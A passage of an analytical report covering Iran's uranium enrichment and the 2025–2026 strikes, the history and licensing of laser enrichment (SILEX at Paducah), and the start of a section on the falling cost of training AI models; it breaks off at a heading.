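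In February 2006 Iran announced that it would restart enrichment. The IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council that year, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran refused to stop. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed a second secret plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain to hold about 3,000 centrifuges.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although Iran was complying with it according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). A year later Iran began to abandon the limits, and in early 2021 it stopped the IAEA from monitoring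 its centrifuge production.

Saboteurs struck Iran's enrichment programme both before and after the agreement. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. In July 2020 an explosion badly damaged a centrifuge factory there, and in April 2021 another attack, probably by Israel, hit the site. Iran responded five days later by starting to enrich uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade.

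### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. They also damaged uranium-processing facilities at Isfahan. Israel killed several senior scientists. Iran then refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. That September, six Security Council resolutions came back into force, requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment.

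The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were negotiating. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum to halt the fighting. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived sanctions without permanently ending them. It allowed 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, but none followed.

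In October the United States and Iran were still bargaining over the strait and threatening new attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that in November the security chief repeated that Iran's enriched uranium would not leave the country. Trump said the next day that the United States did not need a deal.

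### What inspectors know now

Nobody outside Iran can say publicly how much of its enriched uranium is usable. The figure of 440 kg at 60% dates from June 2025. Iran Watch gives a lower figure of 408.6 kg because it uses the IAEA's estimate for 17 May, and Iran was still producing after that date. Iran Watch also lists 274.5 kg at up to 20% and about 5,500 kg at up to 5%. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that the IAEA believed more than 200 kg of the highly enriched uranium had survived, in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz, but the agency has not been able to check.

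In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked for access to count the material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency fears Iran could be moving some of the uranium to the area of the new enrichment plant. The traffic alone doesn't establish that Iran is doing so. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location, its condition or whether it contains nuclear material.

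The number of working centrifuges is just as uncertain. In May 2025 Iran was running about 18,000, and nearly 4,000 of its more advanced machines were installed but idle. Iran Watch thinks some of the idle machines may have survived, because a sudden loss of power or strong vibration does more harm to a spinning machine. Iran could also have stored machines elsewhere during the four years when nobody monitored its factories, though no public evidence shows that it did.

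Inspectors have visited fewer Iranian nuclear sites since the 2026 war. By November 2025 they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the quarter before November 2026. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, so visits there reveal little about Iran's own enrichment.

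Iran and the Western powers disagree about why the inspectors are absent. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle remains and accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access "materially impossible" because of the strikes. Iran has also told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while Trump threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In late November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, went further and ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked sites while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

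Iran's fear is understandable, since an inventory of what survived would also help anyone planning to bomb it. But its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections, and the IAEA cannot rule out diversion without them. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The vote also followed Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at several undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because both can veto it.

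### Too little for one reactor, enough for several weapons

Holdren puts Iran's enrichment capacity before the strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. Bushehr, Iran's only power reactor, needs about 150,000 SWU a year, so Iran could not have fuelled it.

The same capacity was large for a weapons programme because a weapon needs far less uranium than a reactor. A large reactor takes about 20,000 kg of 5% fuel a year, while an implosion weapon takes about 25 kg of uranium at 93%. Each kilogram for the weapon requires about 28 times as much separative work, but the reactor needs 800 times as many kilograms. Holdren calculated that 60,000 SWU a year could in theory have produced enough uranium for about six weapons of the simpler type, or roughly twice as many of the implosion type.

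A plant's purpose therefore can't be inferred from its capacity alone. Holdren thinks Iran probably wanted the option of a weapon, insurance in case Russia stopped supplying Bushehr, and a start towards fuelling future reactors. The stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% is harder to explain as civilian. Bushehr uses fuel enriched to 4.5%, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) found "no credible civilian justification" for accumulating so much highly enriched uranium.

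Even a small surviving part of the programme could matter, because Iran had already done most of the separative work needed to turn its stockpile into weapons-grade uranium, and bombing centrifuge halls does not reverse that work. Holdren estimates that producing the 440 kg took about 55,000 SWU, and that raising all of it to 93% would take only about 1,500 more.

Holdren concluded in May 2026 that a quarter of the stockpile would be enough for one weapon without further enrichment. He also concluded that Iran could in theory produce enough weapons-grade uranium for three weapons within months if it also had 1% of its former centrifuges, and that estimates of the time needed to turn such material into weapons range from a month to a year.

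These conclusions describe what the surviving material would permit. Holdren stresses that nobody can say publicly how much of it Iran can reach. If the IAEA is right that more than 200 kg survived, Iran still has nearly twice the quantity in his example, though some of it may be under rubble. Iran would also need a working plant and people able to make the weapon. The strikes probably slowed work on the weapon itself, because they damaged the facilities for converting uranium to metal and killed scientists with relevant experience.

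### The price beyond the plant

Iran has not published a reliable account of what its enrichment plants cost. Kemp estimated that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would cost $20 million, and scaling that up to Iran's capacity before the strikes gives a rough total of $240 million to $400 million. The real total must be higher, because Iran also tunnelled into mountains, developed several generations of centrifuge and replaced machines that saboteurs had destroyed.

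The wider costs are much larger. Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour, in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (2013), put the cost in lost foreign investment and oil revenue at more than $100 billion. In April 2015 the US Treasury Secretary, Jacob Lew, said that sanctions had cost Iran more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012, and that its economy was 15% to 20% smaller than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued.

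| Item | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Separative work in the 440 kg stockpile, at the record price of $200 per SWU | $11 million |
| One year's output at full pre-strike capacity, at the same price | $12 million–20 million |
| Plants of that capacity, scaled up from Kemp's estimate | $240 million–400 million |
| Lost investment and oil revenue by 2013 (Vaez and Sadjadpour) | More than $100 billion |
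| Lost oil revenue, 2012 to early 2015 (Lew) | More than $160 billion |

The two largest figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Both are uncertain. Lew was defending the sanctions, so he had reason to stress their effect. Some of the sanctions punished Iran for other conduct, such as its missile programme and support for armed groups, and mismanagement also harmed the economy. But even if the nuclear programme accounted for only a tenth of the lower figure, the loss would be $10 billion, at least 25 times the scaled-up cost of the plants. The estimates predate the sanctions that followed the American withdrawal in 2018, the return of UN sanctions in 2025 and the damage from two wars.

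Other countries have suffered as well. The 2026 war killed thousands of people and disrupted the world economy. Vice President JD Vance blamed it for his party's losses in the November midterm elections, and Trump admitted that it had raised costs, though he said he would do it again. A government that relies on force to stop enrichment may therefore lose voters' support for further attacks.

### Latency as an aim

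Iran's leaders may have wanted nuclear latency for its own sake, since it can bring some of the benefits of a weapon with fewer drawbacks. Rivals must consider that an attack might lead the country to finish a bomb. The country can also trade parts of its programme for concessions while remaining in the NPT, and if its security worsens, it already has a head start on a bomb.

Iran's behaviour often fits this aim. In July 2022 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran was technically capable of making a bomb but had not decided whether to do so. Iran would have had little reason to say this if it wanted only reactor fuel, and it would probably have kept quiet if it were secretly racing to build a bomb. Iran also began enriching to 60% ten days after it opened indirect talks with the Biden administration. This gave Iran a stockpile it could bargain with, and in 2026 the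 United States was prepared to waive sanctions if the stockpile was diluted.

The same evidence could describe a government that wanted a weapon but feared the consequences of finishing it. The programme of 1999 to 2003 went well beyond enrichment. According to Iran Watch, American intelligence agencies in mid-2024 dropped their long-standing statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. This weakened the case that Iran was content to wait, though it did not establish that Iran was doing that work. President Masoud Pezeshkian still says that Iran does not seek nuclear weapons.

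Latency did not protect Iran from attack. Israel and the United States struck in 2025, when Iran's stockpile was larger than ever and it had no weapon to threaten retaliation with. A latent capability has to be visible to influence rivals, but that also gives them a target. Rivals also can't be sure that the country will stop where it says it will. Holdren thinks Iran's incentive to build a weapon is surely greater since the attacks of February 2026. The decision whether to build one now belongs to a new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei.

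### Why the capability survived and Iran still has no weapon

Centrifuge technology made Iran's programme hard to remove. It let Iran split enrichment between several sites and put some underground, which would have been impractical with a plant like K-25. The uranium that took 55,000 SWU to produce weighs less than half a tonne. After two bombing campaigns, Iran still has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen, a deeply buried site called Pickaxe Mountain that Trump has threatened to strike, and the knowledge to build more centrifuges. The Arms Control Association, an American group that opposed both attacks, concludes that the programme "cannot be bombed away" and says the 2026 strikes did not fundamentally change its status.

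That judgement is right about the knowledge and probably about part of the uranium, but it understates what the bombing achieved. The strikes of June 2025 halted enrichment at every plant known to be operating, and no public evidence shows that Iran has resumed it. Some of what survived did so because Iran spent heavily on tunnels, not because centrifuges are cheap. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors also makes it hard to distinguish what survived from what others fear may have survived.

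Detection has also worked better in Iran than Kemp's argument about concealment would suggest. Other governments or Iranian exiles exposed both Natanz and Fordow before either plant had enriched any uranium. According to Iran Watch, the 2025 strikes showed that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the programme. A state will struggle to hide even a small building if its own staff may be informants. In 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the programme, as much as Kemp thinks a small plant would cost.

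But Natanz and Fordow were far larger than the plant Kemp worries about. Their discovery is good evidence that Iran cannot easily hide a large programme, but much weaker evidence that it cannot easily hide a single small site. American intelligence agencies have long regarded secret sites as the main nuclear danger from Iran, and Iran Watch thinks the strikes have made Iran more likely to use them. The surviving stockpile adds to that danger because a secret plant that started with it would need to do little further enrichment.

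The comparison with Pakistan supports the view that international pressure restrained Iran. Both countries bought or stole related designs, and Iran had more money from oil. Pakistan made HEU within about ten years, while Iran has had centrifuge technology for more than 35 years without making a weapon. By 2021 Iran could enrich uranium to 60%, which is most of the work of reaching 90%. A technical obstacle can't explain why it stopped there. It probably did so at least partly because it knew that enriching to 90% or testing a weapon could bring an attack.

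Pressure worked best when Iran could get something in return for accepting limits. It suspended enrichment in 2003 while European governments were negotiating with it, and it kept to the 2015 agreement while the United States did. After 2018 the United States restored sanctions without offering an acceptable deal, and Iran's enrichment rose from under 4% to 60%. Iran might have expanded the programme later anyway, because some of the agreement's limits were due to expire. Still, these events suggest that sanctions alone did not hold the programme back.

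Military attacks destroyed more equipment than any agreement had removed, but they also ended most inspections. Before June 2025, the IAEA could state the size of Iran's uranium stockpile to within a few kilograms. Eighteen months later, it cannot say where the uranium is, and Iran's opponents must use satellite images and informants to judge whether to attack again.

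## Laser enrichment, from early trials to the Paducah licence

Researchers have been trying to enrich uranium with lasers since the 1970s, but nobody has yet run a commercial laser plant. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) to build one at Paducah, Kentucky, next to the old diffusion plant. GLE has not yet made its final decision to invest. Lasers might make enrichment cheaper and secret plants smaller, but centrifuges have already done both, which leaves less for lasers to change.

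### How laser light favours one isotope

Atoms and molecules absorb light only at particular wavelengths. These depend slightly on the nucleus, so they differ between uranium-235 and uranium-238. Ordinary light contains too wide a range of wavelengths to exploit the difference, but a laser can produce a range narrow enough that uranium-235 absorbs more of the light. The atoms or molecules that absorb it gain energy, which lets the operator separate them from the rest.

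Atomic methods start with uranium metal, which the operator heats into a vapour. Lasers knock an electron off the uranium-235 atoms, and a charged plate then collects them. Molecular methods start with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that diffusion and centrifuge plants also use. The laser adds energy to molecules containing uranium-235, which changes their behaviour enough for other equipment to draw off gas richer in that isotope. GLE's process, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), is molecular.

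A laser that acted on uranium-235 alone could in theory enrich uranium fully in one pass. The NRC's draft *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026), which the regulator issued in March, describes SILEX in roughly those terms. *SILEX*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, describes a weaker effect, in which the light acts slightly more on uranium-235 than on other isotopes and each pass enriches the gas only modestly. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) keeps the figures secret. CSIS's description is more convincing because GLE's plans include a cascade, which a plant would not need if one pass were enough.

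### The state programmes

Teams in more than twenty countries have researched laser enrichment, and most gave up because of technical difficulties, according to the newsletter of the American Physical Society (APS). The best-funded programme was at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which worked on an atomic method from the early 1970s. In 1985 the US Department of Energy chose that method to succeed its diffusion plants and stopped building a large centrifuge plant in Ohio, the second time the United States had passed over the centrifuge.

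The United States Enrichment Corporation, which took over the government's enrichment business, dropped the Livermore method in 1999 because the likely returns did not justify the risk and further spending. The research cost about $2 billion in total, according to the World Nuclear Association. France ended work on a similar method after a four-year trial that finished in 2003. The trial produced about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 2.5%, which takes roughly 500 SWU if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. The French diffusion plant at Tricastin could do that much work in about 25 minutes.

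Both programmes had shown that lasers could separate uranium isotopes, but like the wartime calutrons, the lasers handled very little uranium at a time. A plant using the atomic method had to keep hot, corrosive uranium vapour flowing, and it needed powerful lasers that could run reliably for years. It also needed uranium as metal, while the rest of the industry handled it as hexafluoride.

Competing technology also improved while the laser programmes were under way. In 1985 American planners were comparing lasers with diffusion plants, but by the late 1990s a laser plant had to beat European and Russian centrifuges to make money. In *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?*, an article for the Breakthrough Institute's journal, Wald calls the further energy saving from lasers modest compared with what centrifuges had already saved. The old expectation that lasers would be cheap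 may have been correct when the alternative was diffusion.

### Undeclared experiments in South Korea and Iran

South Korea is one of two governments that have admitted to laser experiments they had hidden from the IAEA. In August 2004 it told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The IAEA reported that they had made about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%. South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. It disclosed the experiments after accepting a stricter inspection agreement that required it to declare more of its research.

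Iran's work lasted longer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Laser Enrichment and Proliferation Risks* (2011) dates it to the 1970s and says Iran kept the results secret. In October 2003 Iran admitted part of the work to the IAEA, including tests at a pilot plant it had dismantled earlier that year. Its laboratory samples had been enriched to about 15%. In February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran could enrich uranium with lasers but did not intend to do so for the time being.

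The South Korean result shows that a small group with good lasers can reach a high enrichment without inspectors noticing. It is much weaker evidence that such a group could produce the uranium for a weapon. The scientists would have had to make 125,000 times as much uranium to reach 25 kg, at a higher average enrichment, and far larger programmes had failed to increase the quantity. Iran still relied on centrifuges despite having money, a motive and decades of laser research.

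### SILEX and its two licences

The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, with early support from the United States Enrichment Corporation. In 1999 the US government approved the transfer of the technology from Australia. GLE, then controlled by General Electric and Hitachi, was formed in 2007 to commercialise it. Silex Systems now owns 51% of GLE, and the Canadian uranium company Cameco owns 49%.

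GLE has obtained licences for two plants of the same capacity.

| | Wilmington, North Carolina | Paducah, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Licence issued | 25 September 2012 | 30 November 2026 |
| Maximum capacity | 6 million SWU a year | 6 million SWU a year |
| Maximum enrichment | 8% | 8% |
| Announced cost | About $1 billion | $1.76 billion |
| Status | Never built | Awaiting an investment decision |

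GLE blames poor market conditions for the end of the Wilmington project, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. Wald also cites the weak market after the Fukushima accident. Prices support this explanation. The plant's full output would have earned about $200 million a year at the 2018 spot price, compared with $1.2 billion at the record price of 2026. An owner of working centrifuges could wait for prices to recover, but GLE would have had to raise money for a first plant during the slump.

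The Paducah project would get its uranium from an unusual source, the tails left by American diffusion plants. These tails still contain a lot of uranium-235, and the Department of Energy stores them. Under a contract signed in 2016, GLE expects to process more than 200,000 tonnes. One hall would enrich the tails to the uranium-235 concentration of natural uranium, and GLE could sell the product or enrich it further. A second hall would make reactor fuel. The first hall would therefore compete with uranium mines as well as with other enrichers.

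Demand for the fuel has also recovered. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, by NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, US power plants use about 13 million SWU a year and the country produces about 4.8 million. Russia supplies part of the difference, and American buyers want to end that reliance. At full capacity, Paducah would more than double domestic production and increase world capacity by about a tenth from its 2022 level.

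The NRC (2026) finished its review in 16 months, two months early. GLE plans to start commercial operation in 2030 and reach full capacity in 2036. It has begun preparing the site and agreed to sell some future output to Cameco, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). Silex's chief executive says the project still needs a final investment decision. Regulatory approval does not guarantee that it will be built, since the plant licensed for Wilmington never was.

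### What GLE has demonstrated

GLE began a large demonstration at its Wilmington test plant in May 2025, expecting to make hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. That autumn, it announced that the demonstration had succeeded. An independent reviewer confirmed that the process had reached level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale used by US agencies, which means a pilot-scale prototype has worked in realistic conditions. GLE is now working towards level 7, which requires a full-scale prototype.

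The demonstration is good evidence that SILEX can enrich uranium in useful amounts, which earlier laser programmes had struggled to do. It was still tiny by industrial standards. If GLE had made 500 kg of uranium at 5%, that would have taken about 3,600 SWU, which Paducah at full capacity would do in less than six hours. A few months of testing can't establish how often lasers will fail over a 40-year licence, or what replacing them will cost.

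GLE's claims about cost are still projections. The NRC draft reports that the company expects SILEX to cost less to build and run than centrifuges, and describes the technology as still under development. CSIS finds little independent verification of GLE's claim that the technology uses less energy.

Other accounts of the energy use disagree. The APS newsletter said that a laser plant would need only a fraction of the energy centrifuges use, but it also mistakenly described SILEX as an atomic method. The NRC, which had an actual proposal to examine, said in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that the Wilmington plant would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant. The NRC's estimate is better evidence, although GLE may have improved the process since.

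The difference has little effect on the price of enrichment. Electricity for modern centrifuges costs about $5 to $15 per SWU, so even a laser plant that needed no electricity could save no more than that on a service that now sells for $200. To be much cheaper than centrifuges, SILEX would have to save on the plant itself.

The $1.76 billion figure comes from *Global Laser Enrichment Announces Single Largest Investment in Western Kentucky History* (Kentucky Governor's Office, 2026), which presents it as planned investment. The state used it to set the terms of a preliminary tax agreement worth up to $24 million. GLE has not spent this money, and it said in its environmental report that detailed design plans were not yet available. The announcement separately reports more than $550 million in private funding for the project's engineering, design, manufacturing and licensing.

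If $1.76 billion paid for all 6 million SWU of annual capacity, the plant would cost about $290 per SWU of annual capacity. The French centrifuge plant at Tricastin cost about €3 billion for 7.5 million SWU a year, or €400 per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. Adjusted for more than a decade of inflation, GLE's projection implies a substantial saving. But the French figure is for a finished plant, and first plants of a new kind often cost more than their builders expect. Laser enrichment is still "commercially unproven", as Wald calls it, even after the demonstration and the licence.

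The US government has also invested more heavily in GLE's competitors. It awarded GLE up to $28.5 million, while three other enrichment projects received billions of dollars between them. One recipient, a Centrus subsidiary, uses centrifuges. GLE may have received less because its technology was less mature, so the awards are only weak evidence about whether SILEX will eventually be cheaper.

### Would a laser plant be easier to hide?

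In the best-known public study of the danger, the physicist Ryan Snyder modelled a laser plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one weapon a year. *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016), a summary by the journal Science & Global Security, reports his conclusion that such a plant might need less space, energy and technical skill than a comparable centrifuge plant. Snyder did not have access to GLE's design, and the summary says only that SILEX may use the mechanism he studied. It concludes that a formal public assessment should use the real design and operating figures.

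NTI reports that such a plant is estimated to be smaller than a basketball court. It argues that the plant would be much easier to hide in a warehouse than a commercial centrifuge plant, which can cover tens of thousands of square metres. The comparison is unfair because the commercial plant does far more work. Kemp thought a small centrifuge plant could fit in a school cafeteria, and a basketball court is not much smaller than that.

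The argument about electricity has the same weakness. A small centrifuge plant already draws too little power to stand out. Drawing even less would save the operator some money but would hardly affect the chance of detection. Lasers would help more with concealment if the only alternative were gaseous diffusion.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar mistake in the other direction when it argued in 2013 that a laser enrichment plant would be large enough to detect, because the Wilmington plant would need nearly 100 acres and a main building of about 600,000 square feet (56,000 square metres). But that plant was designed to do about a thousand times as much separative work as the one in Snyder's model, so its size doesn't show how small a weapons plant could be. The NRC also expected laser plants to release distinctive traces into the environment, which would help inspectors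 who already had some idea where to look.

Equipment purchases are a stronger reason for concern. Unlike specialised centrifuge parts, laser systems have many uses in industry, medicine and research, so a suspicious purchase is harder to recognise. A country could also build much of the expertise openly. A 2021 presentation to the US National Academies raised the possibility that laser research offers new forms of nuclear latency, since a country might acquire relevant skills without an enrichment programme. South Korea's experiments fit that concern, because they took place in a civil research institute.

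However, NTI also expects high-powered lasers to remain a significant barrier for many states, and says a secret programme would need highly specialised expertise. CSIS thinks terrorist groups could not manage laser enrichment at all and worries instead about countries with advanced industries. The engineering that makes SILEX work is classified, so a new programme would have to rediscover it.

The historical record also gives reason to doubt that laser enrichment takes less skill. Snyder's conclusion comes from a model, while the United States, France and many other countries tried to build working systems and gave up. Most of them wanted to compete commercially, which a weapons programme does not have to do. But Iran's programme did not have to compete either, and lasers still did not become its main method.

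A government that wants a weapon today would have little reason to prefer lasers. It could build a basic centrifuge from a well-understood design, but only a few organisations know how to make SILEX work. Any saving on the plant would also be trivial compared with the damage from sanctions or war. Lasers would be most attractive to a country that had a strong laser industry and whose purchases of centrifuge parts were closely watched, and far fewer countries fit that description than could use centrifuges.

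### The petition for proliferation reviews

In November 2010 the American Physical Society asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider proliferation risks before licensing a plant. NRC's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society* (2010) sets out the proposal, which would have required every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to assess those risks for its facility. Slakey, a physicist who worked on the society's public policy, wanted assessments to address whether someone could easily alter the design to divert material, whether a plant could escape detection, and whether it needed unusual components that governments could track.

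The NRC received 2,389 responses to the petition, most of them identical emails supporting it. Two letters opposed it. The APS noted that GLE had already commissioned an independent assessment without delaying the project, adding much to its cost or revealing secrets. The NRC replied that GLE had commissioned the assessment for its own purposes and had not submitted the result, so the NRC had not used it in the licensing review.

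The NRC rejected the petition in 2013. It argued that a company lacks the intelligence information needed to judge which countries might copy its technology, and that this is a job for the State Department and other agencies. It also said its rules already protect nuclear material and classified information at each plant. The State Department had assessed SILEX when the technology came from Australia, and in the NRC's view this had settled the question before GLE applied for a licence.

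The regulator was right that a company can't assess foreign governments' intentions, but GLE was well placed to answer Slakey's technical questions about the design and its components. The earlier assessment had a different purpose, which was to examine whether cooperation with Australia had adequate controls. It came years before anyone had a plant to license, so it could not have used the results of GLE's later tests.

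According to a summary of Kemp's research at MIT, some commissioners had wanted an assessment first, while others did not want to delay the licence and impose a business risk on the applicant. The NRC did no study of its own. The APS (2013) called the rejection "unfortunate" and said the rule would have immediately raised the barrier against proliferation.

The commission did tell its staff to review the rules periodically to make sure they could meet new proliferation challenges from technologies the NRC had not licensed before (Bavol 2013, *Staff Requirements*). Since the NRC had licensed SILEX the previous year, this wording did not clearly cover a second SILEX plant.

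The public record of the 2026 review contains no sign of the broader assessment the APS wanted. The draft environmental statement lists nonproliferation, IAEA safeguards and the technical readiness of laser enrichment among the issues outside its scope. A separate safety review covered GLE's security and safeguards arrangements, which are meant to protect this plant, its material and its secrets. Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026), which carries the regulator's announcement, mentions reviews of safety, security and the environment but no assessment of whether the technology might spread.

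The commission also removed one opportunity to raise the matter in public. In August 2026 it cancelled a planned uncontested hearing, a type held even if nobody formally opposes an application, and ruled that the proceeding for formal challenges would meet the legal requirement instead (NRC, *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)*, 2026). A licensing board had closed that proceeding in July, and the commission reopened it while an environmental group's appeal was pending. The order is procedural and does not address proliferation.

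### Whether success would spread the technology

The APS also argued that a commercial success might itself encourage countries seeking weapons. The NRC answered that whether a licence shows a technology to be feasible "is not a consideration" in its decisions. This may correctly describe the agency's legal duties, but it does not answer the APS's argument, and the NRC left the wider question to other parts of government.

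Proof that a method works can be valuable even without the details. Most countries that tried laser enrichment stopped because it was difficult, and they could not know whether more money would solve the problem. From a profitable plant, they would learn that a solution exists and that the molecular route is the one to pursue. The American forecasters of 1964 expected knowledge of US centrifuge work to save other countries years, though that knowledge included more than the fact that the machines worked.

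GLE has already sent some of this signal by announcing its demonstration to investors and the press, and anyone following the field knows that SILEX can enrich uranium. One commenter on the APS petition argued that feasibility matters more than commercial success, because even an inefficient pilot plant can be dangerous. The Wilmington test supports that view. If GLE did make 500 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, it did about 70% of the separative work needed for an implosion weapon, although it was making reactor fuel.

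Building the plant would still add to the risk of the technology spreading, because it would train more people and create more suppliers. The National Academies presentation warned that people, knowledge and equipment could pass from a commercial project to a secret one. A. Q. Khan's theft from Urenco is the obvious precedent, and Slakey noted that almost every enrichment technology has been stolen. Classification reduces this risk but becomes harder to maintain as more people need access. GLE expects to employ up to 350 people at full capacity.

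The NRC pointed out that a country's decision to pursue enrichment also depends on its political will, expertise, money and international obligations. The history of the centrifuge supports this, since many countries mastered it and few used it for weapons. The NRC acknowledged that another country could develop SILEX if the United States refused a licence, though it said this played no part in its decisions.

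Other companies are also working on laser enrichment. TerraPower, an American reactor developer, has signed an agreement with ASP Isotopes, which is developing its own laser method in South Africa. Commercial interest would therefore probably continue without GLE, though a successful plant at Paducah would help competitors raise money.

Governments still have time to prepare, because Paducah will not reach full capacity before 2036 even if GLE keeps to its schedule. NTI and CSIS both recommend tighter export controls on specialised lasers. NTI also wants countries to declare more of their laser work to the IAEA, and CSIS wants developers to share design information with inspectors early. Broader declarations may be more useful than export controls, since many lasers have ordinary uses and South Korea's experiments came to light through a declaration. Declarations would work less well in a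 country that refuses inspections, as Iran now does at its bombed sites.

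## The falling cost of a given AI capability

The cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of performance has been falling for more than a decade, as the cost of enriching uranium once fell. Researchers disagree about how fast it is falling, whether small developers benefit as much as large ones, and whether the biggest spenders will keep their lead. Some developers also publish their models, so many people can get a powerful model without paying to train one.

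### What training costs

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and estimate the total with a simple formula:

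C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is the training computation, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The cost of reaching a given score is the computation it requires divided by the computation a dollar buys. Better algorithms reduce the computation required. The transformer, a network design from 2017, needs less computation than earlier designs to reach the same score, and a "mixture of experts" saves computation by using only part of the network for each token. Better data also help, because a model learns less from duplicated or garbled text than from the same amount of good text.

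Cheaper hardware lowers the price of computation without changing the amount needed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the amount of computation a dollar bought on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Less precise number formats increased that amount by up to another factor of ten.

In 2017, training a program to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, which means the cost halved about every six months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

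### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe what falling costs do with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, hardware turns the money into a compute budget b, and algorithms turn that budget into performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The combined function, f_c, is compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for its spending on training computation. Hardware and algorithms improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year. On a graph of performance against spending, the curve shifts left, so more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and up, so each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

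AI performance rises with spending as well as with time, so large investors reach new capabilities first. If every developer has the same technology, the one that spends the most has the best model. Smaller developers reach the same capabilities later, when the leader already has a better model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $100 million to train today and that the cost halves every year. After t years it costs $100 million divided by 2^t. A developer with $10 million can afford it when 2^t reaches 10, after about 3.3 years. A developer with $1 million has to wait until 2^t reaches 100, after about 6.6 years. By the time the developer with $10 million can afford the capability, the developer that first trained it for $100 million can spend the same amount on a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

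In their model, Pilz and colleagues first assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new technology, and that each can use only what it trains itself. They then relax all three assumptions. Leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their algorithms secret, which widens their lead. But they also sell access to their models or publish them, which lets others avoid the cost of training.

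A ceiling on useful performance has the opposite effect to rising investment. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement is now worth very little, and anyone can get a program that is good enough.

### How fast the cost has fallen

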